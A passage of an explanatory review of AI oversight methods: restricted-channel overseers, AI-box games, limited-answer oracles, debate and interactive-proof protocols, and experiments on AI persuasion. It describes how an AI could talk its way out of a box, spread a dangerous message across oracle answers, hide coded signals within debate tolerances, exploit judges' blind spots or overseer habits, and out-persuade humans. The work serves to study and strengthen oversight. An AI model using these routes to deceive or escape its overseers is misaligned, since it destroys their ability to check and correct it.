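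### What overseers lose when they see only pieces

People can do many things they cannot explain, and Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, gave translation as an example. A translator has learned from many sentences and can use that knowledge only when reading a whole sentence. If nobody in the group sees the whole sentence, the translation gets worse. After enough splitting, the group may know no French at all and be able only to recommend a dictionary.

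Wei Dai (2018), in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, argues that overseers would lose more than specialist skills. Corrigibility here roughly means being helpful to users and keeping them in control. He thinks much of what people know about corrigibility, and about what a request means, is as hard to put into words as a translator's knowledge. Someone with a shallow grasp of a language often fails to notice that a sentence is ambiguous, so an overseer made of small pieces would take instructions too literally without realising it. Similarly, a maintainer who reads a whole code change may sense that something is wrong before she can say what, but an overseer who sees one line at a time would miss it.

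Christiano accepted that splitting would lose some abilities but proposed it anyway. He argued that the group could still translate well if it learned to use outside expertise, including human translators. He conceded that outside sources carry risks, but thought his approach might at least separate those risks from the problem of training the AI. Wei Dai replied that consulting human experts raises the same dilemma. If the group consults them in large chunks, it may corrupt them and then learn from the corrupted versions, but small chunks would lose the knowledge it was looking for.

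Wei Dai and Christiano disagreed partly about which failures matter most. Wei Dai imagined asking an AI to make money and having it hack a bank without realizing that the user would object. Christiano called this a failure of competence, which he thought a capable agent would probably avoid, and he thought Wei Dai's objection bore mainly on competence. He was more concerned about an AI that hid the hacking so that the user wouldn't correct it. His distinction between the two failures seems right, but it leaves open whether the simple pieces retain enough competence to be useful. Another commenter was unsure whether any middle setting would give overseers enough information to be competent but not enough to be corrupted. For images, Christiano suggested a game of arguing down to a single pixel, but a commenter objected that people can tell two similar faces apart without knowing how.

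Christiano also wanted safe methods to be competitive, or roughly as capable and efficient as the unsafe alternatives. In a 2019 comment thread, Hubinger wrote that a low-bandwidth overseer seemed unlikely to be competitive and that he would rather filter strange inputs. He gave no detailed argument there, and the person he was answering recalled that Christiano had been evenly split between the two kinds of overseer. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Hubinger distinguished training competitiveness, the cost of producing a system, from performance competitiveness, how well the finished system works. A narrow overseer may do badly on both, because splitting a question into tiny pieces multiplies the work and causes the group to lose skills.

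Commenters on Saunders's post discussed a compromise in which a high-bandwidth system would run just long enough to design a low-bandwidth overseer. A system with 10¹⁵ copies might escape corruption that would affect one with 10²⁰. But if an attack did corrupt the system, the design could carry the attack to the people checking it.

Saunders mentions that the research organisation Ought was running experiments on whether people could solve hard problems by splitting them up. Such experiments can show how much skill people retain when they work this way. To find out how simple an attack can be, someone would have to try to attack the participants.

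### Text-only boxes

An older proposal restricts the AI to text but doesn't limit the amount. Developers would keep an advanced AI on sealed hardware, with a text terminal as its only connection to the outside world, until they were convinced it was safe. In 2002 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that such an AI would persuade someone to release it, and he devised a game to demonstrate this. One player plays the AI and the other plays the gatekeeper, who must keep talking for at least two hours but can refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. The AI player may lie but may not offer real money or make real threats.

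Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July, with $10 and $20 at stake, and both let him out. He later played three more games for higher stakes, winning the first and losing the other two. The players never published what they said. Yudkowsky wanted secrecy because he thought readers would otherwise decide they would have resisted that particular argument. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

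Other players have reported results under similar rules. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch describes being certain of winning but giving in to a housemate after about four hours, with no money at stake. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports playing one game on each side and modifying Yudkowsky's rules after finding fault with them.

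If the reports are honest, some people who felt sure they would refuse gave in to a human opponent using only text. Without transcripts, nobody else can tell why. Commenters on Datawitch's post pointed out that a gatekeeper might give in to draw attention to the dangers of AI, or accept a secret bribe, and that everyone knows no dangerous machine will actually go free. One commenter suggested that a trusted third party read the log and report only whether such explanations applied. Another had won as gatekeeper but had not written about it, so the published games may overstate how often the AI wins. Datawitch defended the secrecy, saying both players would have behaved differently in front of an audience.

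The games do not test Christiano's thresholds either. An AI player who types 1,000 words sends about 2,600 bits by Saunders's conversion, which is 26 times Christiano's upper figure. The gatekeeper also has no independent evidence. If she asks to inspect the AI's source code or test its cure for cancer, the rules have the AI player make up the result. A real overseer could check for herself, and might be harder to persuade. But a real AI might argue better than the human players did. In the experiments reported in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), language models were more persuasive than people who were paid to succeed.

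### An oracle with five answers

An oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume that an oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent, gets its highest reward by escaping, and has at least one possible output that would eventually lead people to release it. Their low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list of answers that its designers believe are harmless. Because the protection comes from the list, it doesn't depend on the oracle's honesty or the overseer's resistance to argument.

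Suppose a maintainer has five possible repairs for a login failure, all written by her colleagues, and has checked that none would do serious damage. She asks an oracle which one will lead to the fewest failed logins over the next week, and it may reply only A, B, C, D or E. The reply carries at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits. If she had no idea which repair was best, an accurate oracle would raise her chance of choosing it from 20% to 100%.

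She can't learn from the reply how confident the oracle is or why it chose C. She also can't learn whether B is nearly as good, whether a sixth repair would be better than all five, or whether the fault is in another part of the software. She could make E mean "none of these", but then she could ask about only four repairs.

A hostile oracle could still name the worst repair, and the overseer could not tell from the letter that it had done so. The damage is limited to what that repair can do, so it matters who wrote the list. If the oracle wrote the five repairs, each could contain thousands of lines of its code, and a one-letter answer would be enough to put one into use. The short list also doesn't remove a biased adviser's advantage, because in the economic models such an adviser never needs more messages than the overseer has actions.

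To give the oracle a reason to answer well, the maintainer can try each repair on a fifth of the users and rank the results. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a scoring rule for choosing among shares. With five options, it would give a reward of (5 − *r*)/4 for naming the repair ranked *r*, so the best repair earns 1 and the worst earns 0. Where ranking every option is impractical, they suggest trying the recommended option alongside a random one and rewarding the oracle for the difference. They also warn about self-fulfilling predictions. If the maintainer watches the recommended repair more closely and fixes its small faults, it may come first only because the oracle named it.

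Repeated questions widen the channel again. Twelve answers with five options each can form 5¹² ≈ 244 million sequences, more than Christiano's lower figure, and 43 can form more than 10³⁰. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require that the oracle optimize only the reward for its next answer, so that it gains nothing by spreading a dangerous message over many replies.

Using several oracles creates a similar problem. Suppose the designers trust no message longer than 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. This is safe if they can check the first half before running the second oracle, but if they can check only the complete answer, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message.

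The same paper describes another design, the counterfactual oracle, which needs no limit on the length of its answers. In a small, random share of cases, nobody sees the answer, and an automatic system compares it with what later happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. In all other cases, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. As long as the automatic system is secure, the oracle gains nothing by influencing readers, because it earns rewards only for answers that nobody reads.

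Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. The error fell to zero when nobody saw the predictions, but predictions that the public saw changed the profits. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after the public saw a prediction of 6, so the network remained wrong in such cases however long it trained. The experiment shows that such an oracle learns to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer. It could not show whether the design prevents manipulation, because the network had no overseer to manipulate. The design also works only for questions that the automatic system can settle while the answer stays hidden. To learn whether a medical treatment works, for example, someone has to carry out the trial even when nobody has read the oracle's prediction.

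## Debate and proof methods in which the overseer checks a few points

The proposals for low-bandwidth overseers restrict everything the overseer reads, whereas another family of methods lets the AI write as much as it likes but makes the verdict depend on a few points she can check herself. Most of these methods use two AIs, so that one can show her where to look in the other's work.

### An argument that ends in one pixel

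*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AIs through a game. Two AIs answer the same question and take turns making short statements, and then a human judge picks the one that gave the most true, useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each AI gains by exposing the other's errors. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

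In their main illustration, both debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, but the judge doesn't. The debaters can talk and draw rectangles on a blank copy, and each may reveal one pixel per game. Suppose the photograph shows a cat. The honest debater draws a small rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. The liar can't admit that there is an eye there, so he calls it a blade of grass. She answers that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Eventually they disagree about the colour of one pixel, and she wins by revealing it. Debaters can also state a pixel's colour without revealing it. If the statement is false, the opponent can prove it by revealing that pixel, so an opponent who doesn't challenge the statement effectively concedes the point.

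When the team played this game informally, the honest side usually won. The judge may hear a long argument, but the only independent evidence she needs is a single pixel, which neither debater can fake. The method fails without that guarantee, just as Irving and colleagues say it is useless to debate the result of a coin flip if the coin stays hidden.

They also ran a small experiment with software in all three roles. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few bright pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six randomly chosen pixels and 48.2% with four. Then an honest player and a liar each named a digit and took turns choosing pixels to reveal. The honest player won on 88.9% of images with six pixels and 85.2% with four, even though the liar could try all nine wrong digits and needed only one to succeed.

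The judge saw the same number of pixels with and without the debate, so the gain came from letting the players choose them, even though the liar chose half. The liar was handicapped by having to name a digit in advance. Without that requirement, when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the honest player's share of wins fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Most of the successful lies passed off other digits as 8s or 9s. The players could reveal only bright pixels, so an honest player could not point to a dark gap where an 8 would have had ink. The experiment predates AIs that could debate well in ordinary language, and its judge saw only pixels, so it could not be flattered or confused by words.

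### Questions too large for the judge

A debate can be short because it follows only one line of disagreement. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice, one of the debaters, states how many primes there are below 2⁶⁴, which is about 18 quintillion. She also gives the count for each half of the range, and the judge only has to check that the two counts add up to the total. If they do and the total is false, at least one of the halves must be false too, and Bob, her opponent, says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and so on. After 64 splits a single number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

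The general result assumes a judge who can do only quick calculations, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If one AI presents an answer unopposed, this judge can settle problems in NP, whose solutions, like a completed sudoku, are easy to check once someone has found them. With two perfect debaters, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy, since real debaters are not perfect and human judges are not algorithms.

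### How few bits the judge needs to read

The judge in the prime-counting example still follows every round. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how much of a debate a judge needs to read. They define the Debate Query Complexity of a yes-or-no question as the fewest bits the judge can read, counting both the question's data and the transcript, while still guaranteeing that the honest debater can win. The transcript can be as long as the debaters need.

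Take the question of whether a file contains an even number of ones. Sampling doesn't help here, because someone who has read all but one of the bits still has no idea of the answer. Let the file be 1011, which has three ones, and let Alice claim that the number is even. The rules make her write out her working:

1. The first pair, 1 and 0, contains an odd number of ones.
2. The second pair, 1 and 1, contains an even number.
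3. Odd and even together make an odd number.

To reach "even", Alice has to falsify a step. If she writes that the second pair is odd, the third step correctly combines odd and odd into even, and only the second step is wrong. Bob names that step. The judge checks Alice's result for it against the two bits it came from, sees that they don't match, and decides for Bob. If Alice's claim had been true and her working correct, any step Bob named would have passed.

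It takes two bits to name one of three steps and three more to check it, so the judge reads five bits, which is more than the file contains. But a file of 1,024 bits has 1,023 steps, and she reads only 10 + 3 = 13 bits. For a file of 2²⁰ bits, or about a million, she reads 23. In general, if a computation has *s* simple steps, she needs at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, rounded up.

The main theorem extends this to everything that debate can settle. With *f* standing for a yes-or-no question about *n* bits of data, it states

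PSPACE/poly = { *f* : DQC(*f*) ≤ O(log *n*) }.

The "/poly" lets the judge use a limited amount of prepared advice that depends on the length of the data but not on its content. So if a debate before a quick judge can settle a question, it can do so while she reads a number of bits proportional to log *n*. In the proof, Alice also carries out the judge's work step by step, while Bob looks for a mistake in it.

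When the answer depends on all *n* bits of the data, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a million bits require only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. This is close to the minimum, but the theorem allows harder problems to multiply it by a constant. If the judge's own work took a trillion steps, the formula would give 43 queries.

These numbers are small even for a low-bandwidth overseer. Twenty-three bits have about 8 million possible combinations, fewer than the 10⁸ random questions that Christiano thought probably contained no attack on a careful person. But the judge gets that protection only if she doesn't read the rest of the transcript. The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never misreads a bit.

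### Errors the honest side cannot find

Bob's task in the prime-counting debate is hard because he may know that Alice's total is wrong without knowing which half contains the error. He could find it by counting if he had unlimited computing power, but real debaters don't.

When researchers tried debate with human players, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate (Barnes 2020, *Debate Update*). This is called the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with 1,000 plausible steps, one of which is wrong. Bob can tell that the conclusion is false but not which step is wrong, so if he has to name the step, he has a one in 1,000 chance of guessing it. The judge can't accept his word that there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about any long and correct argument.

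Letting the AIs argue in shorter steps doesn't remove the difficulty. Brown-Cohen (2024) explains in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* that an AI may reach an answer by a short route that people can't follow, while an argument that people could judge would be too long for even the AI to write out. The debaters then have to explore a huge argument that neither has seen in full.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the error. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one of his estimates and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. An honest Bob only needs estimates that Alice can't reliably improve on.

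For this to work, Alice's argument must be stable, meaning that small changes in Bob's estimates don't overturn the conclusion. If she is defending a pull request, she has to supply enough tests that the code probably works even though Bob is unsure about each test on its own. An honest prover who can find one stable way to split her claim into solvable parts can always win. An honest estimator can win on average with about as much computation as a dishonest prover uses, even when the prover obfuscates.

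*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improves on an earlier protocol whose guarantee held only on average. In the earlier protocol, Bob's winning strategy could depend in complicated ways on what Alice did, and she might still get away with lying on a small share of questions. In the new protocol, honesty is each side's best strategy on every question, whatever the other side does. Bob either objects that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks one of her smaller claims at random for the next round.

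Their example is a claim that holds if most of the published papers on a subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says 66 of them support it. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so she has lied about at least 17 of the 66. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has about a one in four chance of finding a lie. If she had said 50 supported it, a single lie could decide the result and his chance of finding it could be as low as one in 50, so he would object that the argument is too sensitive.

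The measure of sensitivity, ρ, is about 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. If Alice's claims go *d* levels deep, one run of the debate catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ*ᵈ*. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that probability is at least one in 64, so about 190 runs would catch her with 95% probability. Checking every branch, with 99 papers at each level, would take 970,299 checks. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can access human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers.

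Many safety claims in code review are as sensitive as a claim can be. "No line of this change weakens security" is false if one line in 500 does, so ρ is 500. Under these rules, Alice would lose with that argument even if the claim were true. She would need a different argument in which many pieces of evidence overlap, and the theory doesn't guarantee that one exists.

### True statements chosen for a purpose

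Even if the judge reaches the right verdict, a debater can usually win in more than one way. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) examines what the debater can do with this freedom. In the paper's example, a debater wins by truthfully showing that a bridge is unsafe, but it picks evidence suggesting that neglected maintenance caused the damage, a question nobody asked the judge to consider.

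They analyse an earlier protocol in which one debater reports a long series of probabilities and the other can challenge any report that is too far off. Both debaters estimate the probabilities by sampling, so the rules have to tolerate small errors. A debater can exploit this tolerance to send a coded message, shifting every report up slightly if some unrelated hypothesis is true and down slightly if it is false. Each shift is too small to challenge, but the transcript gradually reveals the hypothesis. Until nearly everything about the hypothesis has been revealed, the guaranteed amount of information grows in proportion to the number of rounds and to the square of the shift. A debater that halves the shift therefore needs four times as many rounds to convey the same amount.

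As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent challenge the average error over the last *W* rounds as well as single reports. Shifts in one direction add up, while honest sampling errors tend to cancel, so a longer window catches smaller shifts. They prove that the check catches shifts of at least 1/(*d*√*W*), where *d* increases with how much the final answer depends on individual reports. Without the window, shifts below 1/(16*d*) hardly affect who wins. The window is guaranteed to catch some of these smaller shifts only if it covers more than 256 rounds, and each extra round adds to the judge's work.

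The analysis measures how much the transcript reveals, but the judge might neither notice the hidden message nor be misled by it. Still, the analysis shows that guarantees about the verdict place few limits on what else she comes to believe. The same kind of freedom allowed the summary to leave out the change to session expiry.

### Judges with blind spots

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that an honest debater can show the judge the false step in an argument and still lose, because exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it. Irving and colleagues had earlier worried that judges would favour conclusions they already believed, regardless of the logic.

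Debate can make a judge's small weakness much worse, because the debaters choose what she has to decide. Suppose a judge makes mistakes on 1% of possible questions. If the question were picked at random, she would be right 99% of the time. But in the debate about the file of 1,024 bits, Alice can put her one false step in any of 1,023 places. If she knows of one place where the judge always misreads the working, she can put the false step there and win every time, even if the debate is repeated. If the judge's errors were random instead, Alice could not predict them, and a few repetitions would remove most of the risk.

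In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) suggests designing for errors of this kind. He assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a share ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, is allowed to alter some of the judge's answers, so Alice should rely on arguments that survive a certain number of wrong answers. In a comment, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions people want to ask have no known right answer. This seems a serious problem, since a protocol built for a 1% error rate offers no guarantee if the true rate is 5%. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) list good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate requirements.

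Irving and colleagues suggested a majority vote among several judges. Condorcet's theorem, as stated in *The doctrinal paradox* (2018), is the mathematical case for juries. If jurors decide independently and each is right with the same probability above one half, the chance that the majority is right rises towards 1 as the jury grows. If each juror is right 80% of the time, a jury of three is right 89.6% of the time and a jury of nine 98.0%.

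A debater who can pick the disputed point may be able to push each juror's chance of being right below one half, and then a larger jury does worse. If each juror is right only 40% of the time on that point, a jury of three is right 35.2% of the time and a jury of nine 26.7%. Juries therefore help most when jurors have different blind spots, so that no single lie fools most of them. Nine copies of one AI model might do little better than one copy.

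Splitting a question into parts causes another difficulty for juries. Suppose a change deserves approval only if it repairs the fault and breaks nothing else. One juror believes both parts, another believes only that it repairs the fault, and a third believes only that it breaks nothing else. Each part has two votes out of three, so a jury that votes on each part separately approves the change. If the same jurors vote on the whole question, two of the three reject the change. This is the doctrinal paradox in the paper's title, and anyone designing a debate that breaks claims into parts has to decide in advance whether the jury votes on each part or on the whole question.

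### One AI and one human checker

Debate also needs a second AI that can keep up with the first and is willing to expose it. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that this is realistic and design proofs that a single AI can give. One version works when the answer would stay the same even if a small share of the human judgements behind it were wrong. This requirement resembles the sensitivity condition in Li and colleagues' protocol.

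Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study a person who questions one AI and sometimes makes mistakes. The arrangement looks like consultancy, but the person follows a strict rule:

1. The claim stays fixed. If the AI revises it, the review starts again.
2. In each round she chooses a check, the AI supplies the details she asks for, and she carries the check out.
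3. If a check fails, she rejects the claim.
4. She accepts once enough checks have passed, by a standard she set beforehand. If she runs out of rounds first, she rejects.

The overseer may ask the AI for explanations, but she never counts them towards accepting a claim. She counts only checks that have a known chance of exposing a false claim no matter how the AI responds. An eloquent explanation therefore adds no evidence, though it could still distract her while she checks.

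One such check, which Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977, tests whether an AI has multiplied two matrices correctly. Suppose the matrices are **A** = [1 2; 3 4] and **B** = [2 0; 1 2], with semicolons separating the rows. Their product is [4 4; 10 8], but the AI claims it is **C** = [4 4; 10 9]. The overseer picks a random list *t* of zeros and ones, works out **B***t*, multiplies the result by **A**, and compares it with **C***t*. With *t* = (0, 1), she gets (4, 8) from **A**(**B***t*) and (4, 9) from **C***t*, so the AI's answer fails the check. The list (1, 1) also exposes the error, but (0, 0) and (1, 0) miss it, so the false product passes half the time.

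A wrong product of any size passes a check at most half the time, as long as the overseer picks *t* after the AI has committed to its answer. The chance that she accepts a wrong product after five independent checks is at most (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, about 3%. For 20-by-20 matrices, five checks take 11,700 multiplications and additions, compared with 15,600 for the full product, and the saving grows with matrix size.

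Now let her carry out each check correctly 98% of the time. In the worst case, every mistake lets a false claim through. If *q* is the chance that a false claim passes a correct check and *c* is the chance that she checks correctly, it passes her check with probability at most

1 − *c*(1 − *q*) = 1 − 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51.

Five checks reduce this to 0.51⁵, or about 3.5%. A true claim can fail whenever she makes a mistake, so if the AI always supplies what she asks for, the claim's chance of passing all five is at least 0.98⁵, or about 90%.

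| Checks required | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 98% |
| 4 | 6.8% | 92.2% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | 1.8% | 88.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 81.7% |

These bounds guarantee that the overseer accepts at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones only if she makes exactly five checks. With more checks, she rejects more false claims but also more true ones.

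Zhang and colleagues give an example in which five small checks meet both of these targets, while one complete check of the same product doesn't. The complete check would catch every error if the overseer did it perfectly, but in their model she gets it wrong about 6% of the time because it is more demanding than the small checks. That result depends on the numbers they assumed, and if they halve the assumed mental load of the complete check, it meets both targets too.

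### Where small checks run out

The matrix check works unusually well because one wrong entry affects half of all the possible tests, which isn't true of errors in most work. Zhang and colleagues also consider a conference schedule with 100 requirements, such as that no speaker has to be in two rooms at once. If one requirement fails, a random check has a one in 100 chance of finding it. An organiser who checks correctly 90% of the time would need 332 passed checks to bring the risk of accepting a bad schedule below 5%. She would do better to check all 100 requirements once. Like the claim that a schedule has no conflicts, the claim that no line of code weakens security is false if there is a single exception.

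Follow-up questions don't solve this, because the AI's answers influence what the organiser asks next. She might well find a conflict by asking the AI about a speaker she suspects, but she can't assume that her questions have any particular chance of exposing an error. Zhang and colleagues let her mix such questions with random checks, and count only the random checks' chance of exposing an error. If a fifth of the checks are random, she needs 1,663 passes.

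They also ran simulations in which one language model questioned another without any prescribed checks. On 198 difficult science questions, they told the answering model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to defend a wrong answer. The questioning model, Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted 12 of the wrong answers. When they also told Sonnet that its questioner was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18, but that difference could easily be due to chance. On a harder set of questions, where Sonnet answered normally, Haiku accepted 32.1% of its wrong first answers and 25.0% of its right ones. So questioning can be useless when the questioner can't verify the answers. No people took part in the simulations, and nobody has yet tested how reliably people carry out the checks that the theory requires.

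The proof requires her to be at least 98% reliable in every round, whatever has happened so far and however the AI presents its answers, though her mistakes need not be independent. An average success rate can't establish that. She might, for instance, check most products perfectly but tend to compare only the first number on each side. In the small example, the AI's error is in the second row, so she would pass the false product on all five checks. An AI that had learned of this habit could put its errors where she never looks, and the bound of 3.5% would no longer apply.

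Breaking a question into pieces can also make people less reliable. Zhang and colleagues describe experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but they often disagreed about individual steps, and their combined verdicts were unreliable.

Finally, a proof covers only the formal version of a claim. The maintainer wants to know whether a code change is safe to release, but the statement she can check might be that the login function returns the right result for every password in a list. She could verify that statement with near certainty and still release a change that doubles the time before an idle session expires.

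## Experiments on persuasion that vary the volume, speed and form of AI messages

The risk that a wider channel lets an AI steer its overseer depends partly on how people respond when an AI writes more, replies faster or speaks aloud. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on political persuasion, in which volunteers rate a statement, talk with an AI instructed to change their minds, and then rate the statement again. The most direct test of bandwidth varied the volume and speed of the AI's replies. Other experiments varied the amount of back-and-forth, the medium, what the AI knew about the volunteer and how often the two talked.

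### Short, slow replies

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments, all registered in advance, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, each participant rated a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a partner for two to ten turns, and rated the position again. The website randomly assigned each participant an AI or a human who argued for the position or, in the control group, an AI that chatted about something non-political. Participants did not learn which kind of partner they had.

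The human persuaders included ordinary volunteers, winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, world-championship debaters and professional canvassers. The experts had time to prepare and could win bonuses of £1,000. The AI models, among them Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were instructed to persuade by providing information. In the first two experiments, a conversation with an AI moved opinion 13.9 points further than a control conversation. The AI models moved opinion 6.0 points further than the debaters did and, in the third experiment, 5.9 points further than the canvassers did. In the fourth experiment, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Those who had talked with an AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more.

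Only the second experiment bears on bandwidth. Debaters had a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, review their past results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. Some participants talked instead with a restricted AI that had to write about as much as a debater and wait about as long before replying.

| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before replying | Persuasion compared with the unrestricted AI |
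|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | – |
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | −6.0 points |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | −4.1 points |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 seconds | −4.2 points |

The models followed word limits only loosely, so the researchers reset the target every day for the conversations still to come. If *E* is the debaters' average message length, *M* the AI's average so far and *p* the share of conversations already complete, the new target is

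(*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*).

For example, if the debaters averaged 51 words and the AI averaged 61 over the first half of its conversations, the target for the second half would be (51 − 0.5 × 61) / 0.5 = 41 words.

The restriction made the AI's messages 81% shorter and delayed them by a minute and a half. Its effect on opinion fell by only about 30%, from roughly 14 points to roughly 10, which reduced its lead over coached debaters from 4.1 points to about zero. An overseer who imposed the same limits would still be reading messages about as persuasive as a coached champion debater's.

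### The number of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think the unrestricted AI persuades more because it fits more factual claims into each conversation. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted AI. Across 13 groups of conversations with human and AI persuaders, the number of claims on a logarithmic scale accounted for 89% of the variance in average persuasion. Word count was a weaker predictor. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers detected no difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

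On a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the number of claims goes with the same gain. If the restricted AI lost the 4.2 points only because it made fewer claims, each doubling added 4.2 / log₂(37/12) ≈ 2.6 points. Going from 12 claims to 24 would then add as much as going from 37 to 74, so each additional claim would add less than the one before.

Participants' ratings of their partners fit this explanation. The restriction lowered ratings of argument strength and of how much participants had learned by about 11.8 points out of 100, but it lowered ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood by only slightly more than half as much. However, participants gave these ratings after the conversation, and some may have rated the arguments as strong because they had already changed their minds.

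The experiment cannot separate the effect of length from that of delay, because the researchers changed both together. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may leave people less opportunity to think of objections. The restricted AI also seemed more human, by 7.5 points, which could have made it more or less persuasive. Separating these effects would take at least four groups, with long or short replies arriving either immediately or after a wait. If length makes the AI more persuasive, an overseer should ask for shorter explanations, but if speed does, she could keep the full explanation and wait before deciding.

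Participants did little to filter out false claims. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the number of all claims (*R*² = 0.75). The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up (*r* = 0.05). Participants' sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

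An AI that tries to supply more facts may also make more false claims. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 UK adults. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they told it only to be as persuasive as it could. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and fewer than 10 with other instructions, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims do not seem to be why people were persuaded, since another model told to use fabricated information made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

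Most of the change in opinion faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 participants from the first three experiments with human persuaders rated the same positions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months. This fading is more reassuring for politics than for oversight, because an overseer often decides within minutes of reading, and a change the overseer approves may be in use long before the effect wears off.

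### Choosing the most persuasive of twelve replies

A sender can also become more persuasive by choosing its messages better. In 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift opinion. At every turn, the persuading AI wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made two open models 2.3 points more persuasive on average. The smaller one, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from about 6 points to about 9, level with a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. For models that their developers had already trained extensively, the gain averaged only 0.6 points, perhaps because their candidate replies were more alike.

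By Christiano's measure of complexity, picking one reply out of 12 adds at most log₂ 12 ≈ 3.6 bits. Over a seven-reply conversation that comes to about 25 bits, slightly below the 27 bits he felt fairly safe with. He had in mind attacks much more drastic than a shift of two points, but this small amount of selection still had a measurable effect on ordinary readers.

Differences in developers' training had a larger effect. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, were probably the same size, but the later one was 3.5 points more persuasive and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The 3.5-point gap is nearly as large as the 4.2 points of persuasion that the restricted AI lost in the later experiment, when its messages were less than a fifth as long. The comparison is rough, because the participants and issues differed and the newer version may have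 been more persuasive partly because it made more claims. But it suggests that an overseer who limits message length should also ask what the developers trained the model to achieve.

### Conversation or a single message

Some participants in the 2025 experiments read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. Conversation was more persuasive than the message by 2.9 points (41%) with GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52%) with GPT-4.5. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and let the AI write much more, so the difference may come from the volume of text as well as from the chance to answer objections.

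In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one in two studies of controversial US issues. Hackenburg and colleagues put more weight on their own result because their samples were much larger. That seems reasonable, since a difference of about three points is hard to detect without a large sample.

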